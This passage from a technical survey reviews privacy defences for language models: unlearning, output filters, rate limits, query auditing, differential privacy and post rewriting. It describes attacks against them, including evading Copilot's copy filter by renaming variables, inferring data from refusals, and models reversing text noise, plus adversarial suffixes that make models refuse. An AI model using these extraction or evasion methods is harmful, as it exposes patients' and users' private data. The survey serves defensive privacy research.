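Deletion works well against an attacker who has only the new version. An attacker who kept the old version, or saved its token probabilities for the right prompts, could already extract some of the deleted text, and can extract more by comparing the two versions. This is a realistic danger for models with public weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Using differential privacy in both training runs would limit what the attacker gains from the comparison, because the ε and δ for the two models together are at most the sums of their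 separate ε and δ values.

### Filters on copied text

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced a filter called MemFree, which checks each token before it is added to the output. If the token would complete a run of words found in the training data, the model has to choose another.

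A filter containing every ten-token run in an 800-gigabyte collection took up 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only runs that occur more than once reduced its size to 1.6 gigabytes. The smaller filter covers the text that models are most likely to memorize, but it would miss a clinical note that appears only once.

The filter reliably blocks exact copies of the runs it contains. Models still produced near-copies without being prompted to, for instance by changing punctuation, misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters. When the researchers translated the variable names in a prompt into French, Copilot completed a famous function with French names, and the filter did not block it. Counting near-copies as well as exact ones increased the measured amount of memorized text by up to a factor of two. Ippolito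 and colleagues caution that their similarity score may count some passages that a person would not call copies.

Most reconstruction attacks don't need copied passages. A diagnosis or a telephone number can be shorter than ten tokens, and a model can state it in a sentence that matches nothing in the training data. An attacker can also use the filter to check a guess by asking the model to repeat a sentence that contains it. If the model always changes that sentence but repeats similar ones exactly, the sentence probably contains a run of tokens from the training data.

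A filter that targets specific details can work better for agents. Gurung and colleagues tested one that stripped web searches of names found in private documents, and it cut leaks by about two thirds.

### Hidden probabilities and rate limits

Most attacks on fine-tuned models rank candidates by their token probabilities, including Wu and colleagues' comparison of two model versions. A provider that returns only text makes these attacks harder, because the attacker has to estimate the probabilities from samples. The number of samples needed depends on how likely the secret is. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a diagnosis from 0.1% to 6%, the diagnosis should appear about six times in 100 samples, compared with once in 1,000 before. But if the probability of a name rose from one in ten million to one in a million, the attacker would need millions of samples to notice. Hiding probabilities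 therefore helps most with secrets that the model rarely produces. Furukawa and Oprea's results with Gemini indicate that showing probabilities for only the most likely tokens protects less.

Rate limits cap the number of queries each account can make. The database attack described earlier needed 200,000 queries. At 100 a day, one account would take about five and a half years, but 200 accounts working together would take ten days. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists such collusion and the computing needed to track past queries as the two main problems with restricting queries. It also describes trackers, which are series of permitted queries that together isolate one person's record and take few resources to build.

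Some attacks on language models need so few answers that a practical rate limit cannot stop them. Ronaghi and colleagues found that a single generated note revealed patients' diagnoses, and Desai and colleagues needed one answer to name an author.

### When a refusal gives the answer

Query auditing replaces the fixed limit with an auditor, which compares each new question with the earlier answers and refuses it if the combination would expose someone. Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing* includes an example by Kobbi Nissim of how this can fail.

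Suppose a database holds the daily doses of three patients who take the same drug, and an auditor refuses any query whose answer would reveal a patient's dose. An attacker asks for the total and learns that it is 15 milligrams, then asks for the highest dose. If the highest dose is more than 5 milligrams, the auditor gives it, because the answer doesn't reveal whose it is. If it is exactly 5, all three doses must be 5, so the auditor refuses. An attacker who knows how the auditor works can then infer all three doses from the refusal.

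A refusal can also expose someone the question did not cover. In a variation on another of Shmatikov's examples, three patients each have a test score from 0 to 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would narrow a score to within one point. It refuses to give the sum of A's and B's scores, which reveals that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that B's and C's scores add up to 50. B's score must therefore be at most 1, so A's is too, and C's is between 49 and 50.

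Kenthapadi writes in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier auditors did not account for what attackers could learn from a refusal to answer, and that attackers could use some of these auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database. In 2005, he, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to answer from the questions and the earlier answers, without looking at the remaining data. Attackers have the same information and could work out the decision themselves, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

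In the drug example, a total of 15 could mean three doses of 5, in which case revealing the highest dose would expose every patient's dose. A simulatable auditor therefore refuses the second question whatever the real doses are. This protects the patients but also withholds many harmless answers.

An auditor that rules out every possible exposure must refuse all counts of yes-or-no facts, because a count could expose everyone in a group of any size. If someone asks how many of two patients have a disease, for example, the answer "two" would expose both. Kenthapadi also developed auditors that use a probabilistic definition of a breach, to overcome the limits of the stricter one. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed an auditor without the refusal problem for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

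The principle also applies to the hospital assistant whose refusals revealed who was a patient. The assistant should give the same refusal to every question about a named person, and decide to refuse before it opens any files. A separate program without access to the files could do this more reliably than an instruction to the model.

Refusals do little to prevent inference from public posts. Yan and colleagues point out that these attacks use harmless-looking requests, which don't trigger a model's safety training. Agents that judge the asker's aims, like those Patil and colleagues tested, can refuse some harmless-looking questions, but this depends on the model's judgement and isn't guaranteed to work.

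### A privacy budget for every answer

An assistant can read private files and still satisfy differential privacy if no single patient has much influence on its answers. One design divides the files into groups, with each patient's files in one group, and runs the model separately on each group. Each run votes for the next token. The system then picks a token at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε·v/2), where v is the token's number of votes. Changing one patient's files can move only one vote, so the choice of each token satisfies differential privacy with the chosen ε. The same method can protect training data if the developer trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' votes.

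Every token uses some of the privacy budget. If each uses ε = 0.1 and the total must not exceed 5, the system can produce 50 tokens under simple addition, or about 66 under the advanced composition theorem with an extra δ of one in a million. That is about one paragraph for all users combined, after which the assistant must answer without the files.

Using more of the budget on each token makes the answers more accurate but exhausts the budget sooner. The table shows how many groups must vote for a token for the system to pick it 90% of the time, if no group votes for a different one. The shortlist uses none of the budget because it comes from a public model that has not read the files.

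| ε per token | Tokens before a total of ε = 5 | Votes needed, 50,000 possible tokens | Votes needed, shortlist of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | about 260 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 10 | about 52 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | about 26 | 9 |

This kind of assistant can describe how the hospital usually treats high blood pressure, because hundreds of groups of documents would give the same answer, but it can't reliably say when the teacher's next appointment is, which appears in only one group. Adding documents helps only if they support the same answer.

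### Noise in the text itself

A hospital can add noise to its documents once, before the assistant reads them, instead of tracking a privacy budget across answers. Because of the post-processing property, later answers cause no further privacy loss as long as the assistant never opens the originals. People can also add noise to their own text before they send it to a chatbot.

Word-level differential privacy represents each word as a point in space, moves the point by a random amount, and replaces the word with the one nearest the new position. The privacy guarantee covers one word at a time and is weaker for words further apart in meaning.

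Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can undo the noise that differential privacy adds to text. They showed a model a sample text and its noisy version, then asked it to restore the original of another noisy text. At ε = 12, the recovery rate was 72% for Llama 2 70B, 91% for GPT-4o and 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

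These rates probably overstate the danger to text that a model has never seen. Pang and colleagues assumed that the test passages were in the models' training data and attributed the recovery to that exposure. The noise may also have failed to remove some of the private details. Their example of a noisy text at ε = 8 still contains the writer's name, Tony, and home city, Taichung.

The attack is consistent with the theorem, because at ε = 12 the guarantee lets the odds between two words one unit apart change by a factor of about 163,000, and the ε values for all the words in a text add up. More noise (a lower ε) would protect better, but the text is already barely readable at ε = 8.

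Pang and colleagues also attacked methods that rewrite whole sentences. In their example, the rewritten text is fluent but still reveals nearly every fact about Tony, including the city, the teaching job and the marriage.

### Rewriting posts before publication

The 2026 defence by Yan and colleagues rewrites the clues in a draft post. One language model tries to infer a private attribute from the draft and explains its reasoning, and the program identifies the words that received the most attention in the model's calculations. Another model then rewrites those parts of the post, and the process repeats. For example, if a draft mentions waiting to make a hook turn, the rewritten version might say only that the traffic was slow.

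A second step adds a string of tokens to the end of the post without changing its wording. The program changes the string at random and keeps the changes that make a model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. If a model answers anyway, the program can instead search for a string that leads it to infer a wrong attribute. Together, rewriting the post and adding the string lowered inference accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%.

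Much of that reduction must come from refusals, because even a blind guess about someone's sex is right about half the time. An accuracy below 5% on such an attribute therefore does not mean that the clues are gone. An attacker who gets a refusal can delete the strange ending from the post and ask again, or make the inference without a model. Yan and colleagues report that the defence also works with other models and other wordings of the attacker's question, but an attacker who edits the post is a harder test.

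Searching for a string requires token probabilities, so only the rewriting applies to closed models. On those models, it reduced accuracy more than earlier rewriting methods did. Rewriting removes information from the post, so its protection does not depend on how the model behaves. But it cannot change copies that other people have already made, and a clue that looks harmless in one post may still identify someone when combined with hundreds of others.

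### Defences by location

The table shows the evidence for each defence in each of the three places where a private fact can be. "Guarantee" means a theorem limits what an attacker can learn under the stated conditions. "Measured benefit" means experiments found less leakage or fewer identifying details. "None" includes defences that may slow an attacker but have no theorem or direct test in the studies discussed.

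| Defence | Training data | Files read at answer time | A person's own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP training | Guarantee for the chosen unit | None | None |
| Removing duplicates | Measured benefit | None | None |
| Scrubbing names and numbers | Measured benefit in clinical documents | Measured benefit in clinical documents | Small measured benefit |
| Retraining without the data | Guarantee if the attacker has only the new model | None | None |
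| Approximate unlearning | Measured benefit, often reversible | None | None |
| Output filters | Measured benefit against exact copies | Measured benefit for agents' web searches | None |
| Hidden probabilities and rate limits | None | None | None |
| Simulatable auditing | None | Guarantee for statistical queries | None |
| Judging the asker's aims, or training agents to search discreetly | None | Measured benefit | None |
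| DP for each answer | Guarantee if separate models vote | Guarantee until the budget runs out | None |
| Word-level DP | Guarantee per word if added before training, weak at ε = 12 | Guarantee per word, weak at ε = 12 | Guarantee per word, weak at ε = 12 |
| Rewriting posts | None | None | Measured benefit |
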